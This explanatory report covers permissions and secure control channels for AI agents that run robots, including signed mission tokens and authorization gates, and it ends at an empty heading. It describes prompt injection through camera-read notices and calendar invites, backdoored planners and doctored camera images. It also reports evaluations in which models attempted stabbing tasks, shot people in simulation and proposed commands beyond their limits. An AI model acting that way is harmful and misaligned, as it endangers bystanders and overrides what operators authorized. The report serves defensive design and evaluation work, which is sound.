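# Permissions and secure control channels for AI agents that operate robots, prostheses and other physical devices

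## From an AI agent's decision to a moving device

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Most agents act on software by searching, editing files and sending messages. Some now also act on physical devices through actuators, which are parts such as motors, valves, locks and pumps that turn a command into a physical effect. These devices include delivery robots, factory arms, household appliances and, in early research, prostheses and exoskeletons. Permissioned access means that an agent can use a device function only if someone with authority has granted it, and only within the purpose, scope and time they stated. The control channel is the whole path a command takes from the agent to the actuator. It is secure to the extent that nobody without that authority can insert, alter or repeat a command along the way.

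Hospitals are a useful example because they already use robots for deliveries. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses Relay Robotics machines to transport specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. Developers can also buy access to planning models for robots. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* announces one that orchestrates a robot's steps and is available through the company's public API.

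### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a pharmacist tells a hospital robot to "bring the medicine to the nurse". *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses a nearly identical example and divides a typical system into at least four layers: a user interface, a language-model planner, a translator that turns the plan into device commands, and a low-level controller. The request passes through these layers before it reaches the motors, and something different can go wrong at each handover.

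Problems at the user interface may come from an ambiguous instruction, since a hospital has many medicines and many nurses, or from the identity of the person giving it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a ground robot whose planning runs on a nearby server and a cloud-hosted language model, and lists the threats at six points where data crosses into or out of a protected part of the system. The threats at the interface include impersonation with stolen login details and tampering with the instruction in transit. An attacker who falsifies the status display sent back to the operator can also hide what the robot is doing from the one person placed to stop it. The analysis is theoretical, with no trials on a physical robot, so it identifies what could happen but gives no rates.

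The request then reaches the planner with a description of the scene, notes on earlier steps and a list of the robot's skills. The model returns a plan such as going to the pharmacy desk, finding the package, grasping it, going to the nurse station and handing it over. Wording can change the result even when nobody intends harm. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a robot behaved differently when the same instruction was worded with "grab" instead of "pick up". The choice of model can also change the result. In *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), different models controlling the same robot were given the slang phrase "shake and bake". One model produced a rapid oscillation and a surge forward, and another produced a slow sideways sway. The planner also takes in text that the pharmacist didn't write. If the camera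 sees a printed notice, software may convert the image into words and place them in the same prompt as the request, where the model can mistake them for an instruction.

Next, the translator turns each step into a function call or a message that the robot's software accepts. A vague step can lead it to grant more power than the job requires. For example, "check the package" might switch on video recording when the job needed only navigation. A translator may also fail to recognise an object and settle for the nearest one, which Chepuri and Srivastava forbid in their design. In the architecture that Nagaraja and colleagues modelled, no component between the interface and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the model's training. ROSClaw, by contrast, puts a validator between the model and the robot that blocks speeds above a set limit and any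 interface missing from an approved list.

The controller receives a command, such as a map position, and repeatedly calculates wheel speeds from the robot's sensor readings until the robot arrives. It can carry out a valid command even when conditions have changed and made that command dangerous. For example, an attacker on the wireless link could record a command that was safe a minute ago and send it again. An attacker could also simply jam the link, and a robot without a fail-safe may then continue its last action indefinitely.

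Finally, the motors turn, and the sensors report the outcome to the planner, which uses it to choose the next step. If the report falsely indicates success, the planner will base that step on the wrong robot position. An operator can delete a chat program's wrong answer and ask again, but a robot may already have handed over the wrong package.

### Seconds for a plan, milliseconds for a movement

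Language models are slow compared with moving machinery. Cardenas and colleagues put model inference at 1 to 3 seconds per decision. The three kinds of network link their software supports add between less than 1 and 100 milliseconds, so a faster connection would barely shorten the total delay.

Other parts of a robot run much faster. Learned motion models, which turn camera images and a short instruction directly into movements, run at intermediate speeds; *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) compares eight of them. *HIPC* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose motion planner issues a new path twice a second for a much faster controller to track. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's own account, describes a humanoid with a slow reasoning layer on top of two fast ones. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* specifies how often an outside computer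 must send commands to a single industrial-style arm. The distances in the table are calculated for a machine moving at 1 metre per second, the limit that Cardenas and colleagues set for their wheeled robot.

| Part of the system | Time per decision or cycle | Distance at 1 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | 1–3 s | 1–3 m | Cardenas and colleagues |
| Learned motion model | 100–330 ms | 10–33 cm | *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* |
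| Humanoid motion controller | 20 ms | 2 cm | *HIPC* |
| Joint targets for a humanoid | 5 ms | 5 mm | Figure |
| Actuator or joint commands | 1 ms | 1 mm | Figure; Franka Robotics |

A robot that consulted a language model before every correction would roll one to three metres between corrections. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) puts the usual limit for tasks that involve handling objects in close contact at 33 milliseconds per cycle, about a thirtieth of the planner's fastest time. Control loops close to the motors commonly need 10 milliseconds or less, though *HIPC* uses a 20-millisecond loop.

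Designers split the work between the agent, which selects a goal or a setting, and a local controller, which produces the motion. Robotics used this arrangement long before language models, in a classical three-layer design where a deliberator forms the plan, a sequencer turns it into actions and a controller runs them. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) rebuilds this design for a four-legged robot, with language models in the upper layers. Its planner can call only skills that developers have written and verified, and it never composes a skill's inner workings while the robot runs. A separate reflex layer handles emergencies. A user writes a rule in ordinary language, for example that the robot should step back half a metre when anything comes within 0.2 metres, and a language model converts the rule into a small program in advance. When the rule is triggered, the program runs without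 a language model, and handling the reflex adds about 50 milliseconds.

Commercial designs look similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a high-level model that hands motor execution to a separate, lower-level model. Developers register motion models or navigation software as tools for the high-level model to call. ROSClaw gives its agent slightly more control, because the agent can either send a destination to the robot's own navigation software or send a speed directly, within the cap. For a prosthesis, the equivalent of a destination would be a setting such as a grip or a walking mode. The wearer and the machine would both contribute to the movement itself, an arrangement known as shared control.

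This split also determines what a permission can cover. A person can read and approve a goal such as "go to Nurse Station 101", but not a thousand joint commands a second. Approving a goal requires a readable one somewhere in the system, which newer designs don't guarantee. In Helix 02, the reasoning layer passes internal numerical signals to the layer below, so a checking program placed between the two would have no sentence or named destination to compare with an approval.

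Delay can also be a problem, because a check made when the agent drew up a plan may be out of date by the time the robot carries it out. Many robots continue with the old plan while the model computes a new one, so that they don't have to stand still. The new plan is then based on an old observation, and the robot may already have moved past the state from which the planner started. *HIPC* includes a correction for this.

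### Safety, security and authorization

Safety, security and authorization have separate meanings in this field. Safety means that an action does no harm. Security means that the system resists an adversary, someone deliberately trying to subvert it. Authorization means that someone with authority approved this particular action.

Chepuri and Srivastava define safety and authorization as separate tests. Let *s* be the current state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* a proposed action and *t* the time. The safety test S(s, a) equals 1 if the action is safe in that state under the safety model the designers encoded, and 0 otherwise. The authorization test uses a mission M, which describes the task an operator has approved in structured fields such as destination, object, region and time limit. The mission defines a set Π_M(s, t) of all actions allowed in that state at that time. Their design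 lets an action proceed only if S(s, a) = 1 and *a* belongs to Π_M(s, t). Passing one test does not imply passing the other, because the safety test depends on where the walls and people are, while the authorization test depends on what the operator signed.

Their hospital case shows an action that is safe but unauthorized. An operator approves the delivery of one medicine package from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The model changes the destination, and the robot drives there without hitting anything or speeding. A monitor that checked only for collisions and excess speed would not flag the trip. Even if the notice is true, the delivery to Station 103 is unauthorized, because a notice on a wall has no authority over the mission. The robot should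 stop and ask, or wait for the operator to approve a new destination.

In the reverse case, the robot is heading to its original destination when a visitor steps out in front of it. Its permission still covers driving forward along the corridor, but doing so would hit the visitor. Huang and colleagues make the same point with the command "move forward", which is harmless in open space but potentially catastrophic near a person or a cliff edge. No list of forbidden words can catch this danger, because it depends on the robot's surroundings.

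A system is secure if both tests still hold when an adversary chooses some of the inputs. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traditional division in which safety covers random faults and unintended hazards, while security covers deliberate attacks. The paper argues that the two converge in robots, because an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's laser range sensor, and the robot may crash either way. It defines safety broadly enough to include both faults and attacks. That definition is reasonable for designing a brake, which should work whatever the cause. The narrower terms are more useful for questions of permission, because a brake cannot detect that a robot is delivering medicine to the wrong nurse.

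Neither test guarantees that the job gets done. A robot standing in a corridor harms nobody and may be within its permissions, but the nurse still doesn't get the medicine. An attacker can try to cause this failure by feeding the robot false warnings.

### Where trouble comes from

Trouble enters such a system from four sources, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

An AI agent can make mistakes without any attacker involved. The model can misread a request, pick the wrong object or propose a speed above its limit. Cardenas and colleagues compared four models under identical limits and found that the rate of proposals outside those limits differed by a factor of up to 4.8. This figure shows how much the choice of model matters, but it is not an error rate for ordinary deliveries, because much of the test consisted of prompts that urged the robot to exceed its limits.

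The second source is untrusted text or images, including signs, retrieved documents, overheard speech and answers from outside services. Tricking a conventional vision system usually means making it misidentify an object. Nagaraja and colleagues observe that when a language model reads the vision system's output as text, a doctored scene can replace the entire plan. Some of this material is hard to monitor. If the cloud model consults an outside service while computing, the robot's operator may have no record of it.

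A compromised model or supplier is harder to spot, because the system may pass every ordinary test. Huang and colleagues review studies in which researchers altered a planner during training so that a seemingly harmless command or cue triggered a malicious sequence of actions. Attackers could also use software updates, cloud training systems and shared datasets. Feng and colleagues treat these as a separate layer. Because that layer connects whole fleets of robots to shared models, one breach there could affect many machines.

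With stolen credentials, by contrast, every component can work as designed. A thief who has the pharmacist's password, or the cryptographic key that signs missions, can submit a clear, well-formed request that the robot will treat as authorized.

Security claims depend heavily on which of these sources they cover. Chepuri and Srivastava make the severe assumption that an attacker completely controls the planner, which covers both bad text and a bad model. But they also assume that the attacker never obtains the operator's signing key. Their guarantees hold only if a trusted base of components works correctly, including the clock and the software that estimates where the robot is. Nagaraja and colleagues do consider stolen login details, but they exclude tampering with the model's training or supply chain.

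### Four views of how to give access

Proposals for giving an agent useful access to a device take four broad approaches, which a single device can combine. The first is to trust the model, which is trained and instructed to refuse unsafe or unapproved actions. The second is to enforce permissions outside the model, with a separate program that checks each proposed action against a permission token, a signed and expiring record of what the agent may do. The third is to limit the machine, with safety filters and hardware limits that bound its speed, force or reach regardless of the command. The fourth is to keep a person's approval, so that the device does not move until someone has seen the proposed action and agreed to it.

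## Relying on the model to refuse unsafe actions

Many hazards come from combining actions that are harmless on their own. A household robot can safely put a bottle of pills in a cardboard box or throw a cardboard box away, but if it throws away the box with the pills inside, someone loses their medicine. A rule against this would have to cover medicine, containers, bins and the order of events, and the next household would need another rule for car keys or a hearing aid. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROTEA* that rule-based defences need carefully defined rules and knowledge of the setting, and that the rules usually work poorly in a new one. A language model has learned from a lot of text about pills, boxes and bins, so it can refuse a combination that no programmer listed.

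The other argument for trusting the model is that it makes the agent more useful, since every function an operator withholds is a job the agent can't do. In the wheeled-robot tests by Cardenas and colleagues, the agent could drive, navigate and read sensors, but the rules stopped it from changing any of the robot's settings, even when a change might have helped. The argument is weaker for raw control of the motors, because an agent gains less from that than from a wide choice of tasks. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller or use simple tools.

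Both arguments assume that the model will apply what it knows. Lindahl (2025) describes safety tests in which models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compared losing them to having a leg broken. A fixed list could easily omit this kind of hazard, which a model that grasps context should catch. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports the researchers' conclusion that language models should not be the only systems controlling physical robots. The models they tested are now at least a year old, so conclusions about newer ones need separate evidence.

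### Training a model to decline

In refusal training, developers collect requests that a model should turn down, have people or another model grade its answers, and adjust the model to make highly graded answers more likely. For a robot, the training also has to cover scenes, because a request often doesn't mention the danger visible in the robot's surroundings. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model to recognise people, babies, pets, and fire and chemical risks, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. Google says the software can refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help.

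This training makes a model more likely to refuse unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model may refuse one hazard every time and miss another that is just as serious. Such a pattern appeared in September 2026 in RoboHarm, a test by Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that evaluates robots and, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, publishes its work as open source. The test gave three AI systems control of a pair of robot arms and asked each system to do five dangerous tasks, 20 times each. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* explains that every scene also contained a harmless object the robot could have used instead.

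Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to use a knife on a baby doll and none of the other 80 requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of its 100 trials. The doll task was the only one with a human-like target and the only one whose instruction named a violent act, so the test can't show which feature led Fable to refuse. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that Robocurve used a single fixed wording for each task.

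The third system, Ai2's MolmoAct2, is a learned motion model and cannot refuse in words. It completed only 6 of 100 trials, which Robocurve attributed to a lack of ability. Lack of skill also protected the other two systems' surroundings, as Fable completed 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted and Astra 60 of 97. That protection will shrink as robots become more skilful, whether or not they get better at refusing.

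### Four models under the same limits

RoboHarm shows what models do when someone simply asks for an unsafe action. Cardenas and colleagues measured how often models propose actions that their written instructions forbid. They connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in turn to the same robots. Each model had the same eight tools, for tasks such as reading a sensor or sending a speed command. For the main comparison, each also had the same speed limits of 1 metre per second for travel and 1.5 radians (roughly a quarter turn) per second for turning.

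The researchers ran all 40 tasks on a wheeled TurtleBot3. Twenty had results that could be checked objectively, such as moving forward one metre or patrolling between three points. Ten were open to interpretation, and ten pressed the model to break its limits. Each model attempted every task ten times. The researchers then ran smaller versions of the test on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1.

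The model's tool calls went to the validator first, never straight to the robot. The validator either allowed each call or blocked it and returned a reason, and the software logged every proposal, including the blocked ones. The log let the researchers count forbidden proposals that someone watching the robot would miss, since the robot would stay within its limits whether the model had proposed a legal speed or the validator had rejected an illegal one. The researchers counted a prompt as an out-of-policy attempt if it led to at least one block. The table gives the share of limit-breaking prompts that did so.

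| Model | TurtleBot3, wheeled (100 prompts) | Go2, four-legged (50 prompts) | G1, humanoid (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% |

The 4.8-fold difference is between Llama 4 and GPT-5.2 on the wheeled robot. Llama 4 was also the weakest model at ordinary tasks, but the difference between the highest and lowest models was still 3.4-fold without it. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Among requests that exceeded the speed limits, the median was 22% over the limit for GPT-5.2 and 57% over for Llama 4. The validator blocked every out-of-policy command on all three robots.

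The rates rose with the complexity of the robot. Cardenas and colleagues attribute this to the extra functions, such as walking styles and arm movements, which gave the models more ways to violate the policy. Wider access makes an agent more useful, but it also makes its restraint more important. Stating the limits helped a little. When the researchers removed the numerical limits from GPT-5.2's instructions but kept enforcing them, its rate on the wheeled robot rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the same change raised it from 14% to 22%.

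These percentages come from prompts that pushed for a violation, not from ordinary use. The validator checked only speeds and whether functions were approved, so a robot that used an approved function to drive slowly into someone's leg would have counted as compliant. The models date from early 2026, and the researchers present the figures as an illustration of their method, not a lasting ranking.

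### When the camera misleads the model

A model can base a refusal only on what it perceives. In November 2026 Robocurve published RoboSpoof, a 900-trial test in which it altered the camera images before they reached the model. Arab48, citing CNET, reports that the test used two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all at their highest reasoning settings. Each model controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The five tasks were again hazardous, and included using a knife on a doll and mishandling chemicals and electrical goods.

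ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that each model was tested on each task 12 times under each of three visual conditions, for a total of 300 trials per condition. The images were either unaltered, blurred to imitate an unclear lens, or edited so that dangerous or vulnerable objects looked harmless. In the edited version of the doll task, for example, the doll looked like an apple.

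| Camera images | Trials with a hazardous attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Edited | 291 of 300 | 97% |

The three results point to different failures. With clear images, the models had the information they needed but failed to refuse in about a quarter of the trials. With edited images, even a perfectly cautious model might have gone ahead, since cutting an apple is reasonable. Refusal training will not fix this second failure, because the model is acting on false input.

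The blurred condition is the most informative about the models' judgment. They held back in 219 trials with clear images but in only 37 with blurred ones, even though they could have treated being unable to tell what was in front of them as a reason to stop. A smeared lens or poor lighting could also blur an image, so a robot in a busy kitchen might face a similar condition without any attacker.

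Robocurve supplied the dangerous instructions as ASCII notes, so the test didn't measure whether models would start such actions unprompted. It also counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. The 27% figure is hard to generalise. In RoboHarm, two months earlier, Fable and Astra together attempted 177 of 200 dangerous tasks with unaltered images, or about 88%. The two tests used different tasks and different sets of models, and the totals don't show which difference mattered. A refusal rate quoted for a robot is therefore specific to the scenes and instructions tested.

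In other attacks, researchers have redirected robots' planners through hidden changes made during training, Popular Science reports. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes how researchers redirected planners with text placed in a camera's view.

### Adding a second model to review the plan

A developer can have a second model check for hazards that the first may miss. PROTEA, built by Altaweel and colleagues, uses a language model to judge whether a planner's proposed actions are safe before the robot carries them out. It first removes objects unrelated to the plan from its description of the scene, because a long inventory of a house can distract the judge. The judge then checks the plan one action at a time. If it accepts an action, another language model call predicts how the action would change the scene, and PROTEA stores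 the result in a memory outside the model. The judge receives the updated scene and the earlier actions when it evaluates the next one. If it finds a harmful action, the robot stops and the planner can try again.

In one plan, a robot is supposed to serve coffee, but someone has inserted actions that put a medicine container in a box and later put the box in the bin. A judge given only the last action would know only that the robot was discarding a box. PROTEA's memory records that the medicine is inside, so the judge can object. The researchers had a real robot arm carry out this plan, and it threw the medicine away. That trial showed the hazard was physically possible, but their evidence on detection comes from simulated household plans.

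The tests used 750 ordinary plans from a household simulator, with 91 handwritten harmful behaviours inserted into them. In the hardest cases, at least five innocent steps separated the harmful ones. Six models judged the plans and were scored on precision (the share of flagged plans that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful plans that were flagged).

Every model had a precision of at least 90% when it judged the whole plan at once. Recall varied much more, from 51% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 96% for xAI's Grok-3-mini. Step-by-step review raised recall substantially for the three weakest judges. It barely raised recall for the three strongest and caused many more false alarms, reducing Grok-3-mini's precision from 93% to 69%. Seeing one action at a time, these three flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin, and treated wasteful acts such as throwing out clean towels as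 malicious. All six models found the loss of important items, such as keys and wallets, the hardest harm to detect, which suggests they might also struggle with the medicine example.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than one would expect from these percentages, because harmful plans would be much rarer than in a test set. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the judge would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 plans, and only about one would be real. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms.

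Review also takes time. PROTEA makes up to two model calls for each action. At 1 to 3 seconds a call, checking a 20-step plan would take 40 to 120 seconds, which might be acceptable for a delivery but not for catching a falling glass.

A more basic weakness is that the judge may share the planner's mistakes. Altaweel and colleagues assume a trusted judge with access to the current state of the robot's surroundings. If someone has edited the camera images used to describe those surroundings, the judge will also receive a description that calls the doll an apple. The judge can catch bad reasoning based on an accurate description, but it needs an independent sensor or record to detect that the description is wrong.

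### How far better models help

Supporters of this approach can point to some evidence that models improve quickly. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in control of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools, then staged events unrelated to the delivery. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, and Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Astra 6.2 and GPT-5.6 both come from OpenAI, so models from the same company can differ greatly on this kind of judgment.

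That is real progress, and operators should consider it when choosing a model, but the results are weaker evidence that a model can be trusted with unsupervised access. A model that does nothing wrong in 30 independent runs of a scene could still have a true failure rate of almost 10% in that scene, because a model that failed 10% of the time would get through 30 runs without a failure about 4% of the time. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the usual 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to scenes like the ones they tested.

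A model can also be more capable than another without being more cautious, in which case it will complete more of the harmful tasks it accepts. In RoboHarm, Astra was better than Fable at completing the tasks it attempted, but it refused far less often.

There is a better case for reviewing the model's decisions, because even an imperfect check can stop some bad plans. Arab48 reports on a study of attacks that put misleading text in a robot's view. Defences that included checking the model's decisions before it acted on them greatly reduced the attacks' success. In PROTEA's tests, reviewing a whole plan at once with the right judge caught more than nine in ten harmful plans and raised fairly few false alarms. Such review is useful in a home or a hospital, where nobody can list every hazard in advance.

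### What a refusal can guarantee

A guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. For example, the validator that Cardenas and colleagues used to enforce a speed limit compares the commanded speed with the limit, so a direct speed command above the limit does not pass, whatever the model's input. A model's refusal, by contrast, depends on its training, the wording of the request and the camera image, and an attacker may control any of these. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that an attacker controls the planner completely, so their guarantees do not rely on its refusals.

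A model also cannot guarantee that an action is authorized. It receives both the operator's request and the words on a sign as text, and text alone doesn't prove who wrote it. Even if the model guesses correctly about the sign, that doesn't prove the operator approved the destination.

External limits don't cover every hazard, however. In the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher argues for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These would protect someone near the arm but not the medicine in the box, because a robot can throw a box away slowly and at a safe distance from everyone. For hazards like that, the model's judgment may be the only check before the action happens.

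An operator can reasonably ask a model to question ambiguous requests, notice dangers that no rule mentions and stop when the situation is unclear, but should expect it to fail at each of these some of the time. In the tests by Cardenas and colleagues, GPT-5.2 proposed forbidden actions least often. It still did so in about one of every eleven prompts that pressed for one, and only the validator kept those proposals from reaching the wheels.

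## Granting permissions that the model cannot enlarge

A checking program can store a speed limit as a fixed number because the limit can stay the same for every job, but permissions change from job to job. A robot that should go to Station 101 today may have to go to Station 103 tomorrow, so the program needs a new record of what each job allows, and the model must not be able to alter that record. The model plans the job and proposes one action at a time. An authorization gate, a program outside the model, compares each proposed action with the record and passes it on or rejects it.

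The main attraction of this arrangement is that people can inspect the gate that permits or blocks each action. Nobody can tell from a language model's parameters how it will react to an unfamiliar notice. The core of AuthGuard-R, the design by Chepuri and Srivastava, is about 1,800 lines of Python, and it always returns the same answer for the same mission, action, state and time. An attacker who takes over the model completely can still only choose among actions that the operator has allowed. The operator can also switch to a different model without reviewing the gate again. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, favours such controls because developers cannot yet rely on detecting malicious text, so some limits have to hold whatever the model reads.

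Many agents have no such gate. They log in once and keep the same access for the whole session, so any action the model chooses is automatically allowed. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out that an attacker who plants text in a web page or message then has no check to defeat, because the agent already has the access the attacker wants. In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026) describes an August 2025 demonstration in which a doctored calendar invitation led Google's Gemini assistant to operate lights, shutters and a boiler.

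A home assistant can reasonably both read a calendar and control the heating, but it is a problem if text that arrives through the calendar can turn on the boiler. If each function needs its own permission, the assistant can read an invitation with its calendar permission but cannot use that permission to operate the boiler. Turning on the heating requires authority from the householder, which a stranger's invitation does not provide.

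### An identity for the agent and a narrow token

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, warns against the common practice of connecting an agent to a service with the user's own password. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. When an agent uses an employee's account, the log may show only that the employee's credentials were used, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (2026). If a medicine cabinet opened at 3 a.m. under a pharmacist's name, the hospital couldn't tell whether the pharmacist had requested it, the agent had chosen it, or a thief had used the password.

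An identity only establishes who is acting. The agent also needs permission for the particular action, and under the principle of least privilege it should get no more than the job requires. Organisations rarely manage this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one software project. The job needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access key would give the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach.

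A permission token sets narrower limits. In a factory example from Kolhe, who works for the identity software vendor Okta, the token names the person who delegated the job, the maintenance agent doing it, the service that should accept the token, the permitted operation (writing to an actuator) and the expiry time. Kolhe suggests that tokens for physical operations expire after 5 to 60 minutes, after which a stolen copy is useless. NIST also recommends making the agent prove that it holds a matching secret key, because a service that checks only the token will accept it from anyone who has a copy.

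Kolhe's token would stop the maintenance agent from reading payroll records. But it has no field for how far a valve may open, so the agent could send the actuator any value until the token expires. Permissions for physical devices need to cover the contents of a command as well as its type.

The same gap exists in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 revision, an authorization server interacts with the user and issues access tokens, the agent's software presents them, and the server that offers the protected tools checks them. Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier revision, already required the software to name the server each token was for, which helps prevent a token issued for a calendar from working on a boiler. Under MCP guidance, developers should also request only the scopes,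 or types of access, that an operation needs and add others later.

These measures control which server an agent may use and for which broad functions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes even this control optional. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that the standard doesn't specify how to check the purpose of an individual call, where its contents came from, which steps must come first or which permissions an agent must never hold together. An MCP token can therefore establish that an agent may use a robot's navigation tool, but not whether the destination came from a pharmacist or from text on a poster.

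### From a request to a signed mission

AuthGuard-R fills that gap by making the operator sign the details of the job. First, a program called the mission compiler turns the operator's request into structured fields. These include the robot's identity, the permitted types of action, the objects and regions involved, numerical limits such as speed, the expiry time, any conditions on the robot's state, and which sources of information may affect each field. The compiler may use a language model to suggest values, but a conventional program checks their format and the operator must confirm them. A request such as "bring the package to the office" cannot proceed until the operator has specified which package and which office.

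After confirmation, the software encodes the fields as a fixed string of bytes and signs it with the operator's private key:

σ = Sign_sk(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

M is the mission, and Encode(M) is its standard byte form. The tag is a fixed label added to the front of those bytes so that a signature made for another purpose can't be passed off as a signature on a mission. H is a hash function, which reduces the whole string to a short fingerprint, and sk is the operator's secret key. The result, σ, is the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and changing "101" to "103" in the mission would make verification fail. The permission token consists of the mission, its signature and a certificate identifying the operator.

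Planners express their proposed actions in different ways, from function calls to free text, so a normalizer rewrites each one in a standard form that lists the type of action, the object, the start and end points, any numbers, the tool, and a provenance label for where the information came from. If a necessary field is missing or unclear, the normalizer rejects the action or requests clarification. The gate then makes its checks in this order:

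1. The operator's certificate is valid.
2. The signature matches the mission.
3. The mission has the right format and has not expired.
4. The robot's own records show the mission as active. A completed or revoked one fails here, which stops an attacker from reusing an old token.
5. The robot named in the mission is this robot. A token for a small delivery cart must not work on an industrial arm that happens to accept the same commands.
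6. The action lies within the mission.
7. The action has every approval it needs. Entering a restricted area, for example, may take a supervisor's signature as well as the operator's.

If an action passes, the gate updates the mission's status and records the decision in a log. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would alter every hash after it. A separate safety gate must also accept the action before it reaches the robot's controller. This separation keeps a mistake about who may receive a package from affecting the check for someone standing in the corridor.

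The sixth check is the authorization test described earlier:

a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

The proposed action *a*, with all its fields, must belong to the set of actions that mission M allows in state *s* at time *t*. Trusted components report the time and the state, which includes the robot's position and what it is carrying. For example, the robot may grasp the package at the pharmacy desk before pickup but not at the nurse's station after delivery. Once the mission has expired, the set contains no delivery actions.

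An action is in the authorized set only if it matches every mandatory field. Each of the comparisons C₁ to C_m equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and all of them must equal 1, so six matching fields cannot make up for a mismatch in a seventh. A whole journey is authorized only if every action in it was in the set when the robot carried it out.

### Why the notice cannot change the destination

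Suppose that at 14:10 in the hospital delivery, a notice that Station 101 is closed leads the planner to propose driving to Station 103 instead. The gate compares that proposal with the mission one field at a time.

| Field | Signed mission | Proposed action | Source of the proposed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | This delivery robot | This delivery robot | Robot's trusted identity | Match |
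| Type of action | Navigate, carry, deliver | Navigate | Planner, within the signed list | Match |
| Object | Package P1 | Package P1 | Operator | Match |
| Route | Public corridor | Public corridor | Planner, within the signed region | Match |
| Sensors | Obstacle sensors | Obstacle sensors | Planner, within the signed list | Match |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Trusted clock | Match |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Text read by the camera | **No match** |

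The gate rejects the action solely because of its destination, and can return a code giving the reason. The notice can still be useful, because the planner may infer that a delivery to Station 101 might fail and ask the operator for a decision early. If the operator agrees to the change, the compiler produces a new version of the mission with Station 103 in the destination field, and the operator signs it. The robot then marks the old version as superseded, and the rejected action now passes the gate.

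A provenance label records how information entered the system, not whether it is true, so text from the camera keeps the label "camera" even if the notice is genuine. The policy lists which labels may affect each field. Only an operator or supervisor may set a destination, while a trusted sensor may update the robot's position and the camera may describe the scene. If an attacker who controls the planner claims that Station 103 came from the operator, the claim has no effect because the surrounding software assigns the labels.

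The labels aren't necessary here, because comparing 103 with 101 is enough to reject the action. They become essential when the mission contains a condition. For example, an operator could sign a mission that allows Station 103 if Station 101 is closed. Both destinations would then be on the list, and the decision would depend on what counts as proof of the closure. If a camera's reading of a printed notice were enough, anyone could redirect the medicine by posting a false notice. The operator could instead require a signal from the station's own system.

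### The proof and the tests

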